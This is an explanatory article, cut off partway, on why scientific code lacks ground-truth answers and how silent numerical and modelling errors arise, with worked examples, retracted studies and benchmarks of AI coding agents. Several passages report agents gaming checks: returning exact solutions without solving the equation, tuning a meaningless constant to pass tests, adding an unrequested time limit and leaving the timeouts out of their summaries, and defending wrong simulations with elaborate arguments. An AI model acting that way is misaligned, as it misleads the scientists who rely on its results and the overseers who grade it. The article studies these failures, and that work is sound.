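# Training and evaluating AI on scientific programming without ground-truth answers

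## Why does scientific code often have no known right answer?

Scientific programming means writing software that computes results for science and engineering, such as climate projections, the properties of a molecule or the stresses in a bridge. Language models can now write such software in minutes, and the people who train and grade those models need a way to decide whether a program is correct. They could test most software by comparing its output with the ground truth, which is the correct output for a given input, known independently of the program being tested. For scientific software, they often don't have that ground truth.

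Consider two programming tasks. The first is to write a function that reads a date typed as text and returns the day, month and year. Anyone with a calendar can list correct outputs. The function should accept 29 February 2024 but reject 29 February 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Twenty such cases make a decent test file, which a computer can run in well under a second.

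The other task is to write a program that simulates heat flow in a newly designed engine bracket, so that an engineer can learn how hot its thinnest section becomes after ten minutes. The program runs and prints 187 °C. The engineer has no reference like the calendar to check this against, and wanted the simulation because nobody knew the temperature. A result of 171 °C or 203 °C would have looked just as reasonable.

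### Test oracles and Weyuker's argument

In software engineering, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, its output, and the oracle. The first three are usually easy to set up. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input.

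Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" is the classic statement of the problem. It challenges the assumption, common in writing about testing, that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is right. Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if an oracle exists in theory but finding the correct output is too hard in practice. This includes programs written to find an unknown answer and programs that print more output than anybody could check. Weyuker also described a case in which the tester has an oracle, but it is wrong because the tester misunderstood what the program should do.

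She proposed modest remedies, such as having a second team write an independent program for the same job and comparing the outputs, or testing the program on simple inputs with known answers. A tester can also often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. If the simulation had made part of the bracket colder than everything around it, the engineer would have rejected the result without knowing the true temperature. Testing for a property that every correct output must have is a partial check.

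*Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies published before 2013 and found that scientists in climate modelling, medicine and physics were still running into the cases Weyuker described, along with some she had not stressed.

### Three reasons for a missing answer

Sometimes nobody knows the answer a program should produce. For example, a climate model may compute the average temperature at the end of the century under unprecedented emissions. Nobody has recorded that temperature and no laboratory can measure it, so a tester can only compare the model's output with another approximation.

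In other cases, the right answer could be found, but finding it would be too expensive. Kanewala and Bieman list a 405,000-line program that predicts a product's performance. The alternative to running it is a large, expensive and potentially dangerous physical test. A project might pay for a few of those, but hardly for the hundreds of cases that a software team would want in a test suite.

The answer can also depend on a modelling choice, which is a decision about equations, data, assumptions or settings that the task does not fix and that changes the result. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an example from cosmology. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised an AI system writing a program to predict how galaxies cluster. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint feature in the clustering pattern, and large-scale motions of matter blur it. The programmer has to decide whether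 to treat the blurring as isotropic (equal in all directions) or anisotropic (dependent on the angle to the line of sight). CLASS-PT, the established program used as the reference, has code for both. The AI system chose the simpler, isotropic treatment, and its direction-dependent outputs differed from the reference values by 8% to 86%. After Nguyen pointed to the anisotropy and proposed a redesign, the errors fell to between 1% and 2%.

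Physics settled that choice, but it does not settle all of them. Kanewala and Bieman note that for some programs the expected output depends on an expert's opinion. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) likewise argues that, for software in general, the usual assumption of a single ground-truth oracle is unreasonable because one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

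### Verification, validation and four layers of error

Suppose the engineer does pay for a prototype bracket, and a sensor on it reads 196 °C where the program calculated 187 °C. The program may be solving its equations badly, or it may be solving them perfectly while the equations leave something out. Engineers therefore separate verification, which is checking that a program solves its stated equations correctly, from validation, which is checking that those equations describe the real system well enough. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, calls verification "solving the equations right" and validation "solving the right equations".

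Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, further divides verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, and a team mostly does it once for a given set of options. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run, so it must be repeated for every run that differs much from earlier ones. Kanewala and Bieman found that scientific communities define verification and validation inconsistently, and that scientists tend to treat the code and the theory in it as one thing, so they test the code to assess the theory rather than to find faults. Post, in *Computational science demands a new paradigm*, draws on a comparison of six large scientific code projects and reports that many projects give verification and validation too little attention, which leaves outsiders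 unable to judge the results.

Error can enter the bracket calculation at four layers, and the simplest version of the problem, heat spreading along a thin bar, is enough to show them. The first is the model, meaning the equations themselves:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \alpha \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}$$

Here $T$ is temperature, $t$ is time, $x$ is position along the bar, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. This is a partial differential equation (PDE), which relates a quantity's rates of change in space and time. It holds only if $\alpha$ is constant and no heat escapes from the bar's surface. If either condition is far enough from true, a program that solves the equation perfectly will still give the wrong temperature.

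The next layer is discretisation. A computer cannot track temperature at infinitely many points, so the program stores it at points a distance $\Delta x$ apart and moves forward in time steps of length $\Delta t$:

$$T_i^{n+1} = T_i^n + \frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{(\Delta x)^2}\left(T_{i+1}^n - 2T_i^n + T_{i-1}^n\right)$$

The subscript counts points and the superscript counts time steps. The new temperature at a point is the old one plus an amount proportional to how much warmer its two neighbours are, on average, than the point. Roy shows that this scheme in effect solves a slightly different equation, with extra terms. The largest of these shrink in proportion to $\Delta t$ and $(\Delta x)^2$. Halving the spacing between points therefore cuts the spatial part of the error to about a quarter, but some error remains at any practical spacing.

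Rounding adds further error, because a computer keeps a limited number of digits and loses a little precision with every update. Many programs also solve their equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and stopping early leaves what Roy calls iterative error. Finally, coding mistakes can add error, such as a loop that ends one point short of the edge of the bar.

Comparing the output with the sensor reading tests all four layers together, so even a good measurement is a poor oracle for the code. Errors from different layers can hide one another. Kanewala and Bieman report that rounding, discretisation and simplified models can all mask faults, and they cite scientists who believed they needed new physics or a new algorithm when the problem was a small fault in the program. Comparing with an exact solution of the equations would take the model layer out of the test, but Roy points out that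 few exact solutions exist for complicated shapes or physics. Discretisation and rounding errors never quite vanish, so even a correct program will not match an exact solution digit for digit. Unlike with date calculations, the tester therefore has to set a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as correct.

### Coding agents, benchmarks and verifiable rewards

The author of such a program may now be a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code, runs it and acts on the output. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are the best-known examples. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, observes that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but a scientist may need days or weeks to become convinced that the code is accurate, so checking may be replacing writing as the slow step.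 The fact that code runs is weak evidence that it is correct. Shende and Camburn (2026), in *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation*, use "oracle gap" to describe generated simulations that run without errors but break the laws of physics. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) tested leading models on six problems that use PETSc, a widely used library for large scientific calculations. The models wrote readable, well-organised code but struggled to get the harder problems right.

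An agent that works alone for days needs an oracle more than a person does, because no one is there to notice a strange graph. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the statistical pattern in the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent tested its program against CLASS, an established program for the same job, and the two agreed to better than 1% within a few days. The target was 0.1%, roughly the level at which CLASS agrees with the other standard program, CAMB. This was possible because cosmologists had already written CLASS, whereas the engineer with the new bracket has no equivalent program to test against.

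Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded automatically. A common score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. For scientific code, the grader typically compares the output with a reference solution, which is a program or numerical result treated as correct. Benchmark builders must therefore choose problems whose answers they already have, whereas scientists usually write programs to find answers they don't have. One way to build such a problem is to pick the answer first. For example, a builder can write down a pattern of temperatures, work out what heat source would produce it, and set that source as the problem. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, examined 290 tasks and found a weakness in problems made this way. A Codex agent running GPT-5.2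 passed 80% of 1,450 runs, but in about a tenth of the passing runs its program returned the exact solution, which the data in the task determine, without solving the equation. When the prompt forbade this shortcut, every passing program solved the equation.

Benchmarks usually grade with hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works, to guard against code that fits only the visible tests. Nguyen's agent, for example, passed every test by tuning a constant to 0.27, but the constant corresponded to nothing in the theory and would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different parameters. Hiding a test does not make its expected answer more accurate. The calendar provides that answer for the date function, but for a simulation it is often the output of another program.

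Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses similar methods to train a model instead of grading it. The model writes many programs, an automatic procedure called the verifier scores each one, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the date function, the verifier can run the test file and award 1 if every case passes and 0 if any fails. "Verifiable" means only that a computer can calculate the score. If the verifier approves a wrong program (a false acceptance), training makes the model more likely to write programs like it.

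### What makes tests dense feedback

Programmers often describe tests as dense feedback, even though each result is only pass or fail, because many quick tests run after every edit and the pattern of failures points to the broken part. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes sixteen agents writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. While there were plenty of separate failing tests, each agent took a different one, and a quick option ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. This advantage disappeared when the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which amounted to one enormous test. All sixteen hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, a trusted compiler, handle a random majority of the kernel's files, so that a failure could be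 traced to the few that remained.

A big simulation is more like compiling the Linux kernel than passing a suite of small, separate tests, and there is frequently no trusted program like GCC to compare its output with. Kanewala and Bieman add that some scientific programs take so long to run that testing them on a large number of cases is infeasible. Barnes points out that even when tests are fast and plentiful, passing them confirms how the code behaves on those cases but does not prove that incorrect code would have failed.

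Much of any scientific program is still ordinary code. The bracket simulation has to read the part's shape from a file, convert units and save its results, and a person can list the expected outputs of each job in advance. Kanewala and Bieman describe climate modellers who pulled small testable pieces out of an old program and found two faults that tests of the whole program could not reveal. Yet the same modellers reported that such tests were almost non-existent in their field, partly because of misconceptions about their difficulty and benefits. Some scientific code therefore lacks tests out of habit. Nguyen's project had a reference to test against, and the agent used tests to fix ten of 15 documented problems on its own, including a matrix in the wrong storage order and a grid with the wrong spacing. Three others required a physicist to judge which physics the calculation should contain.

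## How can scientific code run, look right and still be wrong?

Some faults in scientific code are obvious. In the heat-flow scheme for a thin bar from the previous section, let $r=\alpha\,\Delta t/(\Delta x)^2$, and suppose the stored temperatures contain a zigzag error, slightly too high at one point and too low by the same amount at the next. The update formula multiplies this error by $1-4r$ at every time step. With $r=0.25$, the error vanishes in one step. If the programmer lengthens the time step until $r=1$, the factor is −3, and an error of a millionth of a degree grows to about 3,500 degrees in 20 steps. The plot turns into spikes, and within 700 steps the numbers are too large for the computer to store.

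This is a loud failure, as obvious as a crash or an error message. A silent error leaves the program running and its output plausible but wrong. Many silent errors are simple coding mistakes, but a program can also give a wrong result while following a textbook formula exactly, as two short calculations show.

### Cancellation

Most scientific programs store numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Suppose a program needs the value of

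$$f(x) = \frac{1-\cos x}{x^2}$$

for a very small $x$. Near zero, $\cos x$ is almost exactly $1 - x^2/2$, so $f(x)$ is almost exactly 0.5. At $x = 10^{-8}$ the true cosine is about $1 - 5\times10^{-17}$. The largest double-precision number below 1 is about $1 - 1.1\times10^{-16}$, and the true cosine lies closer to 1 than to that, so the computer rounds it to 1. The program then calculates $1 - 1 = 0$, divides by $10^{-16}$, and returns 0 instead of 0.5.

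Numerical analysts call this cancellation. When a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the digits they share disappear and the result consists mostly of earlier rounding error. The size of the error varies erratically with the input. At $x = 1.1\times10^{-8}$ the cosine rounds the other way and the program returns about 0.92. At $x = 10^{-7}$ it returns 0.4996, which is wrong in the fourth digit. At $x = 0.1$ it also returns 0.4996, but for that input the value is correct to four digits, so the error can't be detected from the output alone.

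The repair uses the identity $1-\cos x = 2\sin^2(x/2)$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sin(x/2)}{x/2}\right)^2$$

This version contains no subtraction and returns 0.5 at $x = 10^{-8}$. The two formulas are algebraically identical, so a reviewer checking the original code line by line against the textbook would have approved it.

### Numerical diffusion

The second calculation concerns a pollutant in a river. The current carries it downstream at speed $a$, and mixing spreads it out at a rate set by the diffusivity $D$:

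$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + a\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = D\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

Here $u$ is the concentration. A common way to handle the current is the first-order upwind scheme, which updates each point using its upstream neighbour. Leaving the mixing aside for a moment, the rule is

$$u_i^{n+1} = u_i^n - C\left(u_i^n - u_{i-1}^n\right), \qquad C = \frac{a\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}$$

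The Courant number $C$ is the fraction of a grid cell that the water crosses in one time step. With $C = 0.5$, the pollutant at a grid point should move half a cell. The program only stores values at grid points, so it leaves half the pollutant where it was and moves the other half a full cell. Every step therefore spreads the pollutant out a little, even if the river doesn't mix it.

To find out how much, expand both sides of the rule as Taylor series around the point $i$ and the time $n$. To leading order, the program is solving

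$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + a\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = \frac{a\,\Delta x}{2}\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} - \frac{\Delta t}{2}\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial t^2}$$

For a pattern that simply moves at speed $a$, the second derivative in time is $a^2$ times the second derivative in space. Substituting that in turns the right-hand side into a diffusion term with diffusivity

$$D_{\text{num}} = \frac{a\,\Delta x}{2}(1 - C)$$

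With speed 1, grid spacing 0.01 and Courant number 0.5, this artificial diffusivity is 0.0025. If the river's real diffusivity is 0.001, the program behaves as though it were 0.0035. If the pollutant starts at a single point, then after one unit of time the simulated cloud is nearly twice as wide as it should be, and its peak concentration is about 53% of the true value. An engineer comparing that peak with a safety limit could approve a dangerous discharge.

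The plot would not reveal the error, because the correct answer is also a smooth, bell-shaped cloud centred on the same spot. The total amount of pollutant is also right. Refining the grid shrinks the error slowly. Reducing the artificial diffusivity to a tenth of the real one at the same Courant number requires a spacing of 0.0004, which means 25 times as many points and 25 times as many steps, or 625 times the computation. Other schemes are far less diffusive, but a programmer who sees a smooth plot has little reason to look for one.

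### Boundaries, constants, defaults and skipped cases

Both of those errors come from the numerical method. More often, a small mistake in the setup makes the program solve the wrong problem. Suppose one end of the heated bar is insulated. The code must stop heat from crossing that end, for instance by keeping the last point at the same temperature as its neighbour. If the code instead holds the end at its starting temperature, heat drains out through it, but the temperatures still vary smoothly and stay between the hottest and coldest starting values.

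*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such slips in input files that language models wrote for MOOSE, an open-source platform for simulations that combine several kinds of physics. Five of the resulting diffusion simulations ran and converged without a warning, but each violated its specification in a different place: the boundary condition, the source term, the diffusivity map, the treatment of time or the initial condition.

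Mistakes in constants and units are just as easy to make. *Erratum* (2022) corrects a sunspot study that left out a factor of 2 in the formula for converting radiation intensity to temperature. The omission doubles the temperature calculated from a given intensity. Shende and Camburn cite a 2023 evaluation in which poor handling of physical units was one of GPT-4's common failures on doctoral-level physics problems.

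A correct program can also go wrong later because a library or operating system changes a default setting. A program that is correct for every case its author tried can still be wrong for another, such as a material bent too far to spring back. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), which classifies failures in AI-assisted simulations, describes a related problem in longer projects. An agent picks a numerical parameter or simplifies a shape early on without checking it, and no later step forces anyone to look at the choice again.

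### Three errors that reached print

In 2014 the chemists Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published about 1,000 lines of Python that help chemists identify molecules by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). NMR measures a "chemical shift" for each atom, which depends on the atom's surroundings. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, so the calculation averages the shifts calculated for each shape, giving more weight to shapes with lower energy. The scripts read the energies from one list of files and the shifts from another, and paired the files by their position in the lists.

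This works only if both lists are in the same order, but the scripts never sorted them and used whatever order the operating system supplied. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*, the same data gave the correct shift of 173.2 on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, but 172.7 on the newer macOS Mojave and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux. Upgrading a Mac could therefore have changed the answer even if the script stayed the same. A post on the mailing list of WLUG, a Linux users' group, quotes one of the original authors as saying that the operating system could handle the sorting at the time. The post adds that Python's documentation does not guarantee sorted order.

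Neupane, Neupane and colleagues reported the fault in 2019, while working out the structure of compounds from cyanobacteria. They found it after a graduate student, Yuheng Luo, recalculated shifts that another group had calculated and got different numbers. Chemistry World reported that the differences were below one part per million but could be larger for other molecules. Small differences matter because chemists use the shifts to choose between very similar candidate structures. Bender (2019), in *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, counted 158 studies that cited the 2014 paper, though not all of them used the scripts. Readers usually can't tell which results are affected, because papers rarely mention the operating system. The fix adds a line that sorts the files and a check that warns of mismatched pairs.

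A sign error in a program led Geoffrey Chang's laboratory to retract its structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and measure the intensity of the scattered spots. Heavy atoms in the crystal make certain pairs of spots slightly unequal, and the sign of the difference helps to distinguish the structure from its mirror image. In one of the retraction notices, *Retraction for Ma and Chang*, Ma and Chang (2007) blame an in-house program that changed the sign of those differences.

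Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, deliberately reproduced the mistake by reversing the sign in data from two proteins with known structures and running the standard software. The statistics crystallographers use to detect problems were almost the same as for the correct data, because they depend on the size of the differences, not their sign. The resulting map was just as clear as the correct one, but mirror-reversed. The reversal is easy to see in a sharp map because protein helices normally twist one way, but Chang's first MsbA map was too blurred to show the twist clearly.

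His group then fitted a protein of normal handedness into the reversed map, which put essentially every atom in the wrong place. The poor fit was a warning, but the group attributed it to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the structure at once, which improved the score without improving the structure. The error went uncorrected through five papers published over four years, all later retracted, until other laboratories' work contradicted them. Chang told Gawrylewski, a reporter for The Scientist, that about ten lines of the program were responsible and that he hadn't questioned its output at the time.

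A setting in NASA's Mars climate model may have compensated for a bug. *Correcting a Radiation Code Error* (2021) explains that a coding mistake made water-ice clouds absorb about half as much infrared radiation as they should. The modellers discovered the mistake after publishing a baseline simulation in 2019. When they fixed it, the simulated planet became too wet and too cloudy. They then lowered a parameter that controls how easily cloud particles form, from 0.975 to 0.965, which made temperatures and the seasonal cycle of water vapour similar to those in the 2019 simulation. However, clouds in the main cloud belt were only about half as optically thick as before.

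Before that adjustment, the corrected program matched Mars less closely than the faulty one did. Anyone who judged the code only by how well it matched Mars, including an AI agent told to improve the match, would have had a reason to put the bug back.

### How models fail on quantum solvers

People wrote all of those programs. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure called Q-SAGE to study how language models fail on comparable work. The model writes a program to solve a physics, chemistry or optimisation problem with a quantum algorithm. Q-SAGE accepts the program if its answer matches a conventional solver's within a tolerance. Otherwise the model receives the program's output and tries again, up to ten times.

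The experiment tested five models on five families of problems. Each model attempted four versions of every problem ten times under two kinds of feedback, one of which also revealed the expected answer, for up to 800 attempts per model and family. Every failed attempt went into a category, such as invalid code, misuse of a software library, missing or incompatible packages, wrong data types, running out of time, or "numerical error", where the program ran but gave a wrong result.

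The success rates below are averages over all five models. The last three columns give the number of wrong results out of all failed attempts, worked out from the published percentages.

| Problem | Solved on first attempt | Solved within ten | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons in a solid (Fermi–Hubbard) | 0% | 2.8% | 0 of 800 | 3 of 792 | 1 of 762 |
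| Magnetic spins (Ising) | 29.5% | 88% | 32 of 231 | 36 of 72 | 17 of 45 |
| Dividing a network (MaxCut) | 25.3% | 90.5% | 76 of 359 | 180 of 274 | 22 of 42 |
| Simplified particle physics (Schwinger) | 0.5% | 9% | 3 of 800 | 244 of 742 | 478 of 670 |
| Energy of a hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 29% | 22 of 793 | 621 of 712 | 39 of 43 |

Baresi and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their failures shift from code that doesn't run to code that runs and gives wrong numbers. GPT-5.2, the best of the five models, failed mostly by giving wrong numbers on every problem except the first, where about three quarters of its failures were programs that ran out of time. DeepSeek's failures were mostly invalid code, usually because it mixed plain-language explanations into its answer despite instructions not to, so they are weak evidence about its ability in physics.

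The trend is less consistent than the conclusion suggests. Over all five families, wrong numbers made up 42% of Qwen's failures and 36% of GPT-5.2's, so the better model had the lower share. Leaving out the electron problem reverses the order, with 60% for Qwen and 70% for GPT-5.2. Five models from different companies, all released by February 2026, are also weak evidence for a general law.

Baresi and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing the model the expected answer, and suggest that developers without a reference answer might still reach correct programs in a few rounds. This seems too hopeful, because even when the model couldn't see the reference, the procedure still used it to reject wrong programs and stop at the right one. A developer without a reference would not know which round to stop at.

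### Do better models make errors harder to notice?

A rising share of silent failures can be good news if it rises because the loud failures have disappeared. On the hydrogen problem, wrong numbers made up 87% of Qwen's failures and 91% of GPT-5.2's, but Qwen produced 621 wrong results and GPT-5.2 produced 39. Users need to know how often a program that runs and prints a number is wrong. The counts imply that this happened about a third of the time for GPT-5.2 and at least 88% of the time for Qwen, so GPT-5.2's results were much safer to believe.

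On the particle-physics problem, GPT-5.2 got more programs to run than Qwen did, but it also produced about twice as many wrong results. When one of its programs printed a number, that number was wrong at least 85% of the time. The danger of code that runs but gives wrong results seems greatest when the physics is too hard for the model but the programming is not.

The MOOSE experiment suggests a similar split between programming and physics. Song and colleagues gave models the error logs from their failed runs and let them repair the files. Each component of a MOOSE file contributes a known term to the equations, so the researchers could check the physics separately by rebuilding the equations from the file and comparing them with the intended ones. Of 220 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each left 40% running with the wrong physics, and the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash left 39%. The two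 stronger models got more files to run, and nearly all of the additional files were correct, but they didn't reduce the number of silent errors. These percentages depend partly on the criteria used, since the test for "running" was lenient and a file counted as wrong if it scored below 0.85 on a weighted match with the specification.

Evidence from coding benchmarks is mixed. *SciCodePile* (2026), a benchmark of executable scientific code, found that 85% to 87% of failures by the older StarCoder2 models were syntax errors, which stop a program from running at all. GPT-5 rarely failed that way, but many of its failures were missing fields in the output, which a simple format check would catch. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) classified failed attempts by agents at engineering tasks in scientific software. Claude Opus 5 had the fewest scientific errors, with 58, compared with 77 for Kimi K3 and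 91 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Although Kimi had fewer errors overall than DeepSeek, it made more skipped-case errors (21 compared with 6), in which the repair handled the case at hand but failed on others governed by the same principle.

Some reports also describe errors that are becoming harder to spot. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises an article by Jamie Twiss, who asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that referred to a column missing from its data. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add a check. Twiss argues that coding assistants have since become less likely to fail obviously and more likely to produce code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong, though this was a small test of ordinary code. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes agents that defended incorrect simulations with sophisticated, consistent physical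 arguments and responded to further questions only with more elaborate justifications. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues report in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* that agents rewriting established research software have also introduced divergences through unsuitable simplifications.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), which tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into many small pieces to calculate how it bends or vibrates. The best model wrote correct code in 87.1% of trials without running it, so errors had become fairly rare on tasks with a detailed specification. The paper also tested six of the models as coding agents. Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of getting a task right at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting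 it right all three times.

Hamdi and colleagues then examined 249 runs to find out why agents had submitted wrong code after checking it themselves. In 73.1% of these runs the agent's tests covered too little of the task, and in 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks that wrong code could pass. In 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the program, so the program passed them.

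## Which modelling choices does scientific code hide, and can there be one right result?

A finite element task with a detailed specification has one correct answer, and a grader can check whether an agent reached it. Scientists often start with less, perhaps a question and a set of measurements. The analysis code then contains modelling choices that nobody specified, and two competent people can choose differently and get different numbers.

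### Five choices in a short script

Suppose a lab wants to know how much a coating lowers the peak temperature of the engine bracket. Technicians heat each bracket twice, once bare and once coated, and record its temperature throughout. In simplified Python, the analysis might look like this:

```python
def heating(temp):
    return temp.average_every("10 s").max() - temp.first("1 min").mean()

drops = [heating(b.bare) - heating(b.coated) for b in brackets[:10]]
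drops = remove_outliers(drops, limit=2)
effect = bayes_mean(drops, prior_mean=0, prior_sd=5)
```

The 10-second averaging sets the resolution and flattens any shorter spike. The baseline is the bracket's mean temperature in the first minute, though the programmer could have used the temperature of the room. The stopping rule, in `brackets[:10]`, is to test ten brackets and no more. The next line excludes any result more than two standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation measures how widely the results scatter). The last line adds a prior, an assumption about the answer made before seeing the data. Here, the prior is that the coating probably changes the peak by no more than about 5 °C in either direction.

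Tests can confirm that `remove_outliers` removes the right values for a given limit. They would also pass if the programmer had set the limit to 3 or averaged over 30 seconds.

Now suppose the ten brackets give drops of 3, 5, 1, 4, −2, 2, 6, 0, 17 and −6 °C, with a mean of 3.0 °C. The standard deviation is 6.1 °C, so the outlier rule removes the 17 and the estimate falls to 1.4 °C. A colleague instead reads in the lab notebook that the sensor came loose on the fifth and tenth brackets, and removes their values of −2 and −6, which raises the estimate to 4.8 °C. Both exclusions are defensible, because the outlier rule can catch faults that nobody noticed, while the notebook rule removes only known faults, whether or not the result is convenient. If the manufacturer will pay for the coating only when it lowers the peak by at least 3 °C, the two rules lead to opposite decisions.

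The prior matters too. If $n$ results have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, a prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$ pulls the estimate towards zero:

$$\hat d = \bar d\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}$$

| Analysis | Estimated drop (°C) |
|---|---|
| All ten brackets, no prior | 3.0 |
| Without the outlier | 1.4 |
| Without the two loose sensors | 4.8 |
| Without any of those three | 3.0 |
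| First nine brackets only | 4.0 |
| All ten, prior with $\tau$ = 5 °C | 2.6 |
| All ten, prior with $\tau$ = 2 °C | 1.6 |

Every program behind this table could be free of bugs.

Coding agents sometimes make such choices without mentioning them. *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, a post on the blog Marginally Interesting, describes an agent that added a 30-second time limit to a simulation without being asked. Nine of the 20 cases ran out of time, and the agent ignored this in its summary. The time limit had in effect excluded the slow cases, which may well differ from the fast ones.

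### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers have measured how much such choices matter by giving the same data and question to many independent teams. In the best-known study, *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams with 61 analysts tested whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found statistically significantly higher odds for dark-skinned players, and nine did not. Other analysts' ratings of each analysis didn't explain the spread, so a grader could not have found the answer by picking the best-rated team.

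In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a similar study on brain imaging in which 70 teams analysed the same dataset, and again the results varied between teams. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes two more studies. In one, 73 teams testing the same hypothesis about social policy disagreed even on the direction of the effect. In the other, the results of 164 finance teams differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis, and one team's error bar does not include the variation between teams.

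The finance study took 343 researchers the equivalent of about 27 years of work. AI agents reduce that work enough that researchers can repeat the study design and deliberately vary it.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data. They used four language models and told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so that they would all measure the same thing. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and passed 67% of them. On a question about television news and political opinions, even the approved runs gave both positive and negative estimates. The agents differed in which variables they controlled for, how they pooled survey years and how they calculated standard errors.

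The wording of the prompt shifted the conclusions. Bertran and colleagues compared agents told that the hypothesis was implausible with agents told to search for supporting results. The share concluding that the data supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs from the most aggressive prompt and 23% from a neutral one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a larger effect from beliefs alone. In four fields, agents given opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions.

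Gao and Xiao used no slanted prompts. They gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked each to test six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed. Agents typically found that volume grew 6.1% a year if they measured it in dollars and fell 4.6% if they counted shares. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. In another case, the agents chose the same measure of market efficiency, but some kept its sign and others took its absolute value, which changed the typical estimate from −0.6% to +1.6% a year.

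Much of the disagreement was between agents running different models. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. After receiving written reviews from other AI agents, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of results hardly changed. Showing them the five top-rated reports shrank the spread by 80% to 99% among agents converging on the same type of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. It is hard to explain switches in both directions as a considered judgement about which measure is better.

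However, some results reported as conflicting are compatible. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression in a US health survey, and another to find no link. Each agent reached the conclusion it was assigned. The first estimated that each extra unit of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.0045 points lower. The second estimated a rise of 0.0005 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. That interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first.

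### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

If a published method were complete, an agent should be able to rebuild the analysis from it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested this on 48 social-science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. The agents received the data, a description of the methods extracted from the paper, and the results tables with the numbers removed, but not the paper itself or its code.

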